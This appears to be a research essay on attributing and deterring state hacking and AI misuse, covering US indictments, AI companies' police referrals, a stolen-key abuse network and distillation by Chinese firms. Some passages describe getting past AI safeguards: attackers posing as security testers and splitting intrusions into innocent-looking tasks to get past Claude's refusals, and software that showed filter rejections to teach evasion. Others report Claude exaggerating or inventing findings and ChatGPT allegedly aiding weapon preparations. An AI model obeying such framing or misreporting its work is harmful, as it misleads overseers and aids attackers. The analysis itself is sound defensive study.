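By June 2016, security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). But about nine-tenths of the fall in espionage had already happened by the month of the agreement. Some of the fall may have been preparation for Xi's visit, since FireEye saw a further drop just before it.

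Nguyen credits the charges because intrusions had been rising until April 2014 and fell in May, but the figures don't clearly show that the charges caused the drop. The counts for May and June were close to those of the previous winter, so the first drop may only have been the end of a brief peak. The charges also came late in May, and a monthly count can't show whether the decline had already begun. The chart counts an intrusion in every month that it lasts, so the count also falls when victims find and remove old intrusions, even if the hackers are trying as hard as before.

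### Other explanations for the fall

Publicity alone probably didn't cause the decline. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a detailed report on Unit 61398 that identified some of its officers. Two months later Mandiant saw no change in the attacks. Obama also raised the hacking with Xi three times between June 2013 and March 2014, and intrusions stayed at roughly the same level. If American pressure caused the decline, it did so only after the government added charges, an arrest and later the threat of sanctions.

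Reforms inside China could also explain much of the fall. Xi was centralising control of the army and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain, which would have included officers who hacked companies on the side. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who writes for Lawfare, favours this explanation. Nguyen objects that the anti-corruption campaign began in early 2013, more than a year before the decline. But such a campaign can take time to reach a particular unit, and the reorganisation continued until at least 2016. FireEye thinks the reforms, public exposure and American pressure all contributed.

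The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Nguyen doubts this because another security company, CrowdStrike, saw a similar fall, and because Chinese hackers were still using their old methods against important government targets. However, CrowdStrike can't count undetected intrusions either. FireEye describes one group that replaced many of its tools, probably because a published report had exposed one of them. Another group stopped attacking American organisations but continued to break into those in Taiwan, India and Japan.

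A sceptic told The Christian Science Monitor that FireEye's sample was too small to show a rise or fall. The drop was so large that sample size is unlikely to explain it. American pressure probably contributed, but a single series of figures can't separate its effect from that of Xi's reforms.

### The return of Chinese hacking

The improvement lasted about three years. Even after the agreement, FireEye saw 13 Chinese groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. By late 2017 researchers were reporting more theft of trade secrets, and some thought the hacking had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. In *Careful What You Wish for* (2018), the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, judged the threat "transformed, not diminished" because China's hackers had become more professional.

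It was hard to prove whether this broke the agreement. The agreement allowed hackers to steal secrets for the army but not for companies, and a hacker who steals the design of a navigation system might be working for either. In April 2018 CNAS, the same think tank, still found little evidence of blatant violations. Later that year the Australian Strategic Policy Institute concluded that China was clearly or probably breaking its promises to the United States, Australia and Germany, as Segal reports in *China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property*.

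In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men linked to the ministry with taking part in a 12-year hacking campaign against companies that run other firms' computer systems. Twelve allied governments condemned China. The Justice Department also wanted sanctions on several Chinese firms, the punishment most likely to hurt the hackers' employer, but the Treasury reportedly resisted because it feared escalating the trade war.

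More recently, the Chinese group Volt Typhoon has broken into American infrastructure, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a future conflict, and Salt Typhoon has broken into telecoms companies. Hurel and Mott cite both groups as reasons Western governments are reconsidering how to deter such attacks. The 2015 promise covers only commercial theft, so China could carry out both kinds of intrusion without breaking it.

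### Groups that carried on

Russian operations continued after the first charges. In February 2018 prosecutors charged 13 employees of the Internet Research Agency and the agency itself, which had spread propaganda on American social media around the 2016 election. They then charged the chief accountant of the wider programme. Hinck and Maurer's list of cases dates the activity in that case up to October 2018. The GRU reacted to international criticism of Russia by hacking the critics, including the World Anti-Doping Agency.

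North Korea's hackers had a strong financial reason to continue. In September 2018 the United States announced charges against Park Jin Hyok over the attack on Sony and the WannaCry worm, which damaged computers around the world. In 2021 it charged him and two others over a series of thefts that had continued until August 2020. Nguyen calculates that the successful thefts in that case totaled more than $872 million, about 3% of North Korea's annual economic output. In March 2022, the group behind those thefts stole cryptocurrency worth over $600 million.

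CrowdStrike also found that the activities of several charged state hacking groups "show no signs of diminishing", according to OODA Loop's *New report questions effectiveness of cyber indictments*. Experts told TechTarget that charges hampered the groups but had not reduced the number of attacks.

### Status, thrills and money

Nguyen tries to explain why charges might stop some hackers but not others. The dissertation focuses on "bare" indictments, which are charges against people in countries without an extradition treaty with the United States. Nguyen argues that because prison is unlikely in these cases, the real punishment is being publicly labelled a criminal. The label hurts a hacker or government that wants prestige, and may outweigh the fun for someone who hacks for excitement, but it matters little to someone who wants money and still gets it.

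Nguyen classes the Chinese officers as status-seekers and considers them deterred. North Korea's thieves wanted money and kept stealing. Two Iranians had attacked hospitals and the city of Atlanta with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Nguyen classes them as thrill-seekers and says their attacks stopped as soon as the United States announced the charges.

The idea is plausible, but the study's design makes it hard to test. Nguyen judges each hacker's motive mainly from the charges and press releases, and whether a case fits the theory can depend on that judgement. American prosecutors charged the Chinese officers with breaking into computers for commercial advantage and private financial gain, yet Nguyen classes them as seeking prestige because China's government treats scientific and business success as a source of national pride. The Iranians demanded ransoms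 in Bitcoin, so another researcher might class them as profit-seekers, and their case would then count against the theory.

Nguyen also looks for special circumstances when a result doesn't fit. Charges against the Mabna Institute, an Iranian group that stole research from universities, failed to stop hackers whom Nguyen considers prestige-seekers. Nguyen's explanation is that the United States imposed sanctions at the same time and so had nothing left to threaten. But the ransomware charges, which Nguyen counts as a success, also came with sanctions, although on two other Iranians.

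Comparing the periods just before and after each announcement is a sensible way to rule out slow changes, but it can't rule out other events in the same weeks. There is also no comparison with similar groups that the United States left uncharged. The Danish DNA study could compare thousands of men, whereas Nguyen has a few dozen indictments, only some with clear outcomes. The safest finding is that the indictments did not deter hacking for money, because the North Korean thefts continued on a huge scale.

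### Attacks that never happened

Nguyen points out that prosecutors can only charge people who went ahead with hacking, so a list of charged hackers leaves out everyone who was deterred. Even if charges deterred half of a country's potential hackers, none of that half would appear on the list.

Counts of intrusions can make charges look less or more effective than they are. Suppose a country's hackers would carry out 100 intrusions a year, and charges lead them to abandon a fifth of their plans. If the country also expands its hacking force by half, victims will suffer 120 intrusions and the charges will look useless. Now suppose the charges deter nobody, but the hackers learn from them how to hide, so investigators detect 30 of the 100 intrusions instead of 60. The recorded number will fall by half, and the charges will look very effective.

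Governments may have better evidence, such as intercepted messages in which hackers discuss the charges, but they rarely publish it. *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?* (Maurer and Hinck, 2019) notes that even the effects of disrupting a group may stay classified. In *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, Soesanto (2022) complains that researchers without such data have mostly borrowed theories from other fields. Supporters of charges can therefore explain away unwelcome figures by citing attacks that the charges might have prevented, while critics can cite attacks that nobody detected.

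### Other reasons to name and charge hackers

Maurer and Hinck think officials have overstated how much charges deter hacking, but they see other benefits. Published evidence helps security teams recognise a group's methods, and it can persuade experts who doubt the government's claims. For example, many had questioned whether North Korea attacked Sony until the charges against Park provided extensive technical detail.

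Exposure can also disrupt a group. After the United States and its allies named several GRU officers in 2018, the investigative website Bellingcat used the names to find a vehicle registration list that appeared to identify 305 of the agency's staff. Boyusec, a Chinese company, disbanded a month after prosecutors announced charges against three people who worked there. Prosecutors didn't mention China's government in the charges, so it could drop the company without admitting anything. Proxies who want to travel may also refuse further work, because the United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries.

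Charges can provide a basis for other penalties. The Commerce Department cut off the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua's supply of American components in the same week that prosecutors charged the company over stolen American designs. Charges also show which acts a government considers unacceptable. The G20 group of large economies adopted the rule against commercial hacking, so the twelve allies could hold China to it in 2018.

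Charging state hackers also has drawbacks. Published evidence may reveal how American agencies obtained it. Prosecutors also need time, and they did not charge the GRU officers who hacked the Democratic Party in 2016 until July 2018. Other governments may retaliate by arresting Americans. Hinck and Maurer also warn that charges have less effect as they become routine, especially if the hackers face no other consequences.

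### Threats or constant disruption

Recent proposals disagree about what should follow a public accusation. *Beyond Denial*, written by Siebens and Pytlak (2025) for the Stimson Center, argues that defences have not discouraged attackers enough. It proposes that governments say in advance which acts they will punish, agree on how much evidence an accusation needs, and then impose lawful penalties such as sanctions. One obstacle, which the paper acknowledges, is that governments avoid punishing spies harshly because they don't want their own spies treated the same way. For example, American prosecutors brought no charges when hackers, probably Chinese, stole the records of 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office. Hinck and Maurer suggest that officials saw the theft as traditional espionage.

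Hurel and Mott, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, ask how Britain could deter a second attack after a first had endangered lives. They recommend a separate strategy for each hostile state, using diplomatic, economic and covert measures as well as cyber operations. Governments would respond sooner to small intrusions, so that the consequences for the attacker built up over time. Hurel and Mott would also leave some doubt about the exact limits. Siebens and Pytlak prefer clearer limits to reduce the risk of miscalculation, but an attacker can also learn from a precise limit how far he can safely go.

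Supporters of "persistent engagement" think threats of punishment are the wrong tool for everyday hacking. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, adopted this approach in 2018. Its supporters argue that rival states are in constant contact online, so it is better to keep interfering with their operations than to retaliate after an attack. They still rely on threats to prevent cyberattacks as destructive as an armed attack. In May 2025 Emily Goldman, a strategist at the US National Security Agency, said the United States wanted to constrain its opponents before they act.

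Disruption can work even on people who aren't afraid of punishment. In June 2014 the FBI and its partners took down GameOver Zeus, a network of hijacked computers that the Russian criminal Evgeniy Bogachev had been using to steal bank details and to search for information of interest to Russian intelligence. The takedown interrupted both without an arrest.

But disrupted groups can rebuild, as many attack-for-hire sites did after police seized their domains. Soesanto cites a similar judgement by Europol, the European Union's police agency, that even successful operations against criminal networks have little long-term effect on organised crime as a whole. Hinck and Maurer accept this limit and compare charging state hackers to policing organised crime, where police try to reduce criminals' gains and catch some of them but don't expect to end the problem.

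Constant disruption between states also carries a risk that ordinary policing doesn't. Siebens and Pytlak warn that the methods used to stop an intruder often look like preparations for an attack. A government that finds American hackers in its networks may not be able to tell whether they are there to stop an operation or start one.

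## AI users traced and reported to police

Many people who misuse a chatbot are easier to identify and reach than hackers working for a state, because they use their own accounts and live where local police can visit them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported several users for planning or threatening violence, and police arrested some of them before anyone was physically hurt.

### A murder plan told to ChatGPT

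In March 2026 Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, began telling ChatGPT about a breakup. His messages turned from jealousy to threats of rape, murder and suicide, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on one in USA Today. He wrote about places his former girlfriend often visited and said he would kill her by the end of the month.

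OpenAI detected the threats, reviewed the conversations and told the FBI. In May the FBI passed about two months of Zhou's messages to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office, where a deputy saw repeated rehearsal and planning in them rather than vague anger. Officers then checked on the woman, who had saved screenshots of harassing and threatening messages, many from app-generated phone numbers. Colton (2026) reports in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* that detectives compared these with the chats and found details that pointed to Zhou. They arrested him in May.

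Zhou faced up to 25 years in prison. On August 13 he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats and unlawful use of a communication device. Under the plea deal he avoided jail and a felony conviction. The judge gave him eight years' probation, including two with a GPS ankle monitor, banned him from having weapons and ordered him to stay away from the woman.

The chats helped attribute the anonymous harassment to Zhou, and his arrest and probation made it harder for him to continue. It is less clear whether any of this prevented a murder. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that Zhou told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but that his lawyer says he owned no guns. It also dates the threat to kill her "by the end of this month" to March. If that is right, the deadline had passed weeks before the sheriff's office received the chats.

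### "Like a diary"

Another Florida case moved much faster. On September 26, 2026, a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company contacted the authorities. Deputies arrested her at home, and by September 30 prosecutors had filed a felony charge under a Florida law on threats of mass shootings and terrorism, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*.

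The woman later said she used AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff. Her remark could matter in court, since someone who writes in a diary doesn't expect to frighten anybody. The chat alone doesn't show whether the report to police prevented a shooting or led to a felony charge for something she never meant to do.

Brazilian authorities arrested a 36-year-old farmer and accused him of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who objects that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida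 police also received only Zhou's side of the conversation. Without the replies, a court can't easily tell whether a user was planning a crime, inventing a story or responding to the model's encouragement.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI had a similar warning before a school shooting in Canada and did not pass it on. Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the account. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk, and OpenAI closed the account, Mother Jones (2026) reports.

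On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. Victims' families have sued OpenAI, and one complaint alleges that the safety team had urged management to notify the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026).

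OpenAI's log therefore contained an early warning, but it did not prevent the attack. Afterwards the company used its records to help the police investigation, but nobody was left to punish. The ban also had limited effect. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had found Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public.

Reporting her to the police in June 2025 might not have prevented the attack, which was still eight months away. The police would have needed grounds to act on messages in which OpenAI saw no imminent plan. But they could have combined the messages with whatever else they knew about her, which OpenAI could not do.

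The company's safeguards may also have failed. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a Mother Jones investigation alleging that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and told her how to test her gun's magazine. If the allegations are true, refusing these requests would have made her preparations harder, whether or not anyone called the police.

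### Changes after the shooting

OpenAI has loosened its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it found that account today. The company also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

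In her letter of February 26, O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" earlier. Global News asked when the criteria took effect and got no answer. The date matters because if OpenAI loosened the criteria before the shooting, it could have rechecked the accounts it had already banned and found Van Rootselaar's.

In October OpenAI announced more preventive measures. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and the company may suspend the user's account if this happens repeatedly. ChatGPT will also refuse to reconstruct past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026).

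Canadian authorities have pressured OpenAI, the only party they can still hold responsible. The federal government threatened legislation and reconvened a panel on online harms, The Logic reports. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over documents, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Families filed the first seven lawsuits in April, and survivors have since filed 30 more, according to a news story on the law firm Edelson's website.

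### The New Hampshire robocall

Identifying an offender whom police can arrest doesn't guarantee a conviction. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call that used an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice to urge them to save their votes for November.

The calls displayed a false number, but phone companies keep records of the calls they pass to one another. Investigators used these records to trace the calls through a carrier, Lingo Telecom, to a company in Texas. Audio analysts at the security company Pindrop linked the voice to software from the AI company ElevenLabs. A magician publicly identified the man behind the calls when he told NBC News that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid him to make the recording. Kramer then admitted his role.

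The US Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He said he had wanted to warn people about AI, and his lawyer argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had not approved it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every charge. Kramer said he would not pay the fine.

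The tracing succeeded, but too late to protect the voters, and a better watermark would not have changed the verdict. Whether the case deterred other consultants is unknown, because the consultant received a large fine but was acquitted. The settlement with Lingo may do more to prevent future calls, since it also required the company to check its customers and their caller IDs more carefully.

### When companies contact the police

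OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a review in stages. Software flags a conversation, then trained staff read it in context and can close the account. They pass the most serious cases to investigators, and OpenAI notifies the police if it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against a ban. According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI doesn't automatically report people who talk about harming themselves.

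Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company share data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. As written, this is broader than OpenAI's rule because it covers property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. The wording doesn't show which company reports a larger share of its users.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026, and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Without those numbers, it is unclear how many of the referrals averted attacks and how many sent police to people who were only venting.

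The authorities also ask companies for users' data. Content requests are for a user's conversations, and non-content requests are for other information about the account. The table combines figures from OpenAI's half-yearly reports and its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Requests to OpenAI | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
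| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose from 71 to 794 in a year and a half. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. In the same period, Anthropic provided data for both of the content requests it received and seven of the 20 non-content requests. It received no emergency requests.

Police requests usually help to attribute a crime or build a case against a known suspect, while a company's referral can alert the police to someone they did not know about. Companies make far more reports about child sexual abuse, which US law requires them to report when they find it. OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2026. OpenAI mostly decides for itself which threats of violence to report.

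### False alarms and private conversations

A lower threshold for reporting would catch more attackers, but also many more innocent people. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning an attack, and its software flags 90% of the planners and one in 10,000 other users. That gives 900 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones, which human reviewers then have to tell apart.

| Reviewers' approach | Planners reported | Innocent people reported | Share of reports that are wrong |
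|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: report 80% of the flagged planners and 1% of the others | 720 | 500 | 41% |
| Loose: report 95% of the flagged planners and 5% of the others | 855 | 2,500 | 75% |

These figures are invented, but they show the choice that OpenAI faced after Tumbler Ridge. The looser approach finds another 135 planners and sends the police to another 2,000 innocent people. It may still be worthwhile if officers make a brief, polite visit, but not if they break down the door.

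The Canadian law professor Michael Geist opposes lower thresholds for this reason. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues that forcing companies to report what users write in private would encourage surveillance and expose people to unwarranted investigations. Geist also expects the duty to spread to email, text messages and stored documents. He accepts that reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better in hindsight, but thinks OpenAI should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it. He wants companies to publish their reporting criteria and yearly totals, and the government to set uniform rules if the criteria prove too strict.

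The families reply that OpenAI's reviewers had already invaded Van Rootselaar's privacy by reading her messages, and that keeping what they found from the police protected her at the expense of everyone else. This is a strong argument for reporting a conversation that staff have already judged alarming, but a weaker one for reading more conversations.

Lawsuits could also push companies to report too many users. If a company can owe large damages for failing to report a planned attack but nothing for a mistaken report, it has reason to refer every doubtful case to police. People who need to talk about violent thoughts might then stop doing so, including those whom a sympathetic answer could have calmed. Publishing the number of mistaken referrals would put some pressure on companies to make fewer of them. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes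 that it has not committed to publishing error rates or referrals by country.

### Will publicity deter people or silence them?

If the Florida arrests prevented anything, they did so because the police had early warning. Zhou and the woman in Lee County wrote as if nobody was watching, although both companies' published rules allowed the companies to contact the police. If fear of being identified had stopped the two from writing, the police would have had no warning.

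After the second arrest, the Lee County sheriff told AI users that "you are never truly anonymous". Such publicity may deter some people from violence, but it may also lead others to hide their plans from chatbots. Suppose 100 people are planning attacks and 40 of them tell a chatbot. The company reports half of those 40, and the police stop 15 attacks. If publicity halves the share who confide, the police will stop only seven or eight. To prevent as many attacks as before, the publicity would have to deter about eight of the 100.

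The most dangerous users may be the hardest to deter. Zhou wrote about killing himself after the murder, and Van Rootselaar did kill herself, so the threat of prison was a weak deterrent for both. Publicity is more likely to deter people who make threats in anger, many of whom would never have acted on them.

Others could move to open-weight models, in which case the public would lose both the warning and the refusals. Nobody has shown that this is happening on a large scale. Van Rootselaar used a second ChatGPT account, which suggests that convenience can outweigh caution even for someone a provider has already banned.

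AI companies could look for an effect by counting flagged threats per million users before and after a well-publicised arrest, and comparing the area where it made the news with similar areas where it didn't. The study of British police adverts against attack-for-hire sites used a similar comparison. But a fall in flagged threats would be ambiguous, so researchers would also need figures on violence and on the AI tools that police find on suspects' devices.

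| What would-be attackers do | Flagged threats | Attempted attacks | AI tools on suspects' devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up their plans | Fall | Fall | No clear change |
| Stop confiding in chatbots | Fall | Stay level or rise | Fewer violent chats |
| Move to services without logs | Fall | Stay level or rise | More open-weight models |
| Ignore the publicity | Stay level | Stay level | No clear change |

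Mass shootings are too rare for a local comparison to show much, but stalking and domestic violence are common enough to study. Police already search suspects' phones and computers in many of these cases, so they could start recording which AI services they find.

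## AI misuse traced to foreign criminals, companies and governments

AI companies also trace misuse to people and organisations abroad, often in places where the police who receive their reports have no authority. The companies have responded by banning accounts, publishing names, suing, and making the misuse harder to repeat. Since 2024 they have tried these measures against criminals, spies and rival AI developers.

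### A market in stolen keys

In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request to prove the customer has an account. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 had stolen keys from several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Members of the group sold other people access to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, which ran on Microsoft's computers. The users made thousands of harmful images, often sexual pictures of celebrities.

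The usual records did little to identify the culprits. The keys in Microsoft's log belonged to the victims of the theft, and Microsoft stores requests and images for only 30 days. Each image carried provenance metadata naming Microsoft's service, but the group's software could remove this and substitute its own. The software also showed users when Microsoft's filter had rejected a request, which helped them learn how to get around the filter.

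### Naming the members

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on December 19, 2024 (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024). It argued that the court had jurisdiction partly because organisations in Reston, Virginia, manage the .org and .net web addresses that the group used. The judge allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on, regardless of where the group's members lived.

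Microsoft told The Record and other outlets that the seizure also helped its investigators look further into the group. The complaint credits the identifications to "investigation and discovery", discovery being the process by which a party to a lawsuit can demand evidence from others. The members' own carelessness and disloyalty may have helped too. In an online discussion, someone claimed that the member known as Fiz had leaked his first name on code-sharing sites, and a second post linked to a matching LinkedIn profile. Suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reproduces some of these messages, but does not explain whether they led to any of the identifications.

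On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Other defendants appeared to live in Austria, Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. Microsoft had also identified members of the group in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the one in Illinois for a similar reason.

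Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and elsewhere. There appear to be no public reports of an arrest or a judgment since then. Microsoft claims a "powerful deterrent impact" on the members, and their messages suggest some were frightened. But others responded by publishing personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, and the messages don't show whether anyone gave up the business.

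The wider trade in stolen AI access has continued. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that several criminal groups now break into companies mainly to steal access to AI. One French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. Without counts of thefts before and after the lawsuit, it is impossible to tell whether Microsoft deterred some thieves.

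Fraud can also be hard to notice without a stolen key. A China-based company used Claude to write messages from invented people on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 users. The company's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Anthropic banned the accounts and sent details to Apple and Google, which run the app stores. Being removed from those stores would probably hurt the company more than losing its Claude accounts.

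### A spying campaign run with Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

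The hackers got around Claude's training to refuse such requests by claiming to work for security companies that were testing defences, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

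Anthropic gave no reason for blaming China's government and published no technical evidence, such as internet addresses, that other investigators could compare with their own records. Outsiders therefore have to take the accusation on trust. Anthropic may have had good evidence, since it held the account details and the hackers' requests. Publishing these could have helped the hackers hide next time.

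Anthropic later traced another spying operation to Chinese speakers who were probably in Changsha, Hunan province. They targeted about 50 organisations, including foreign governments, and collected material that matched the priorities of a state intelligence service. Two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group's language and choice of targets don't show whether they were working for the state, hoping to sell to it, or building a reputation.

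Sceptics can also question how much of the 2025 attack Claude carried out. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the practical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that didn't work, so its share of the work is a poor measure of how much it helped. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it recommends AI to security teams as a defence against such attacks.

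### Spying after the bans

State-linked hackers kept using Claude. Anthropic's September 2026 review, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking group that spied on Ukrainian officials, European governments and makers of military drones. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI to rebuild its malicious software whenever security products recognised it. Anthropic gives more of its reasoning about the group's identity than it did in 2025, citing an operator's language and online name, the group's methods and targets, and a match with public reports on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence.

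According to Anthropic, the method it exposed in 2025 has since spread to every type of attacker it investigates. It warns that investigators can no longer infer from a sophisticated attack that the attacker is sophisticated, which removes one of the clues that used to point to governments. However, Anthropic selects its most notable cases for publication, so they can't show whether spying with Claude is rising or falling overall.

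None of the hacking cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, the most capable and most tightly restricted models. This may be a sign that denial works, but Fable was publicly available for only about two of the nine months, so hackers had little time to misuse it.

There is clearer evidence of users moving to other models. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that secretly gave biologists, some of them at military institutes, access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The operator returned within days, then changed the platform to send biology questions that Claude would refuse to more permissive models. The ban did little by itself, but the expected refusals kept those questions away from Claude.

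### Tracing millions of requests to Chinese companies

The third kind of misuse is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of doing this with over 16 million Claude exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that had many fake accounts.

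Investigators can sometimes recognise a copied model by examining it, but Anthropic worked from the requests. Large numbers of accounts were sending similar prompts aimed at the same few abilities. Some of the accounts shared payment methods and were active at coordinated times. Anthropic then linked each campaign to a company:

- **DeepSeek:** Data attached to the requests led to particular researchers at the company.
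- **Moonshot:** The data matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- **MiniMax:** The timing fitted the company's public plans for new products. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. This is more detail than Anthropic gave about the 2025 spying campaign, though it still didn't publish the underlying records.

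The accusations didn't stop the copying. Anthropic's figures from September 2026 include all three companies again, along with four new ones.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure, but it ran a reseller through a shell company |
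| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure, but it bought records of other people's exchanges |

DeepSeek's two-week total in July was about 80 times its February total. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the February figures don't specify a period. Even so, public exposure did not stop DeepSeek or Moonshot.

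Bans didn't stop them either. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. At the campaign's peak, about 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 850 each. At that rate, an account that stayed open for a week would have provided roughly 6,000 answers.

The campaigns also made Anthropic's logs harder to interpret. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in ten days. The logs would therefore contain requests from people who had never chosen to use Claude, including someone handling data from a Russian defence agency. An investigator could mistake that person for a Claude customer evading the ban on Russia.

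### Denials from China

The accused companies have said little in public. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba first appeared in June, in a letter seen by Reuters. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered the accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list three months later.

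China's government has responded more forcefully. On September 8 the US National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. The next day China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). The ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

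Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method and uses it on its own models. It objects to fake identities, stolen payment cards and evasion of its ban on Chinese customers, so the ministry doesn't answer the complaint by pointing to common practice. Outsiders can't easily check the ministry's claim that the accusations are groundless, because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has kept its records private. The American agencies' statement supports Anthropic's account, but the strength of that support depends on whether the agencies had their own evidence.

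### Blacklists and chips

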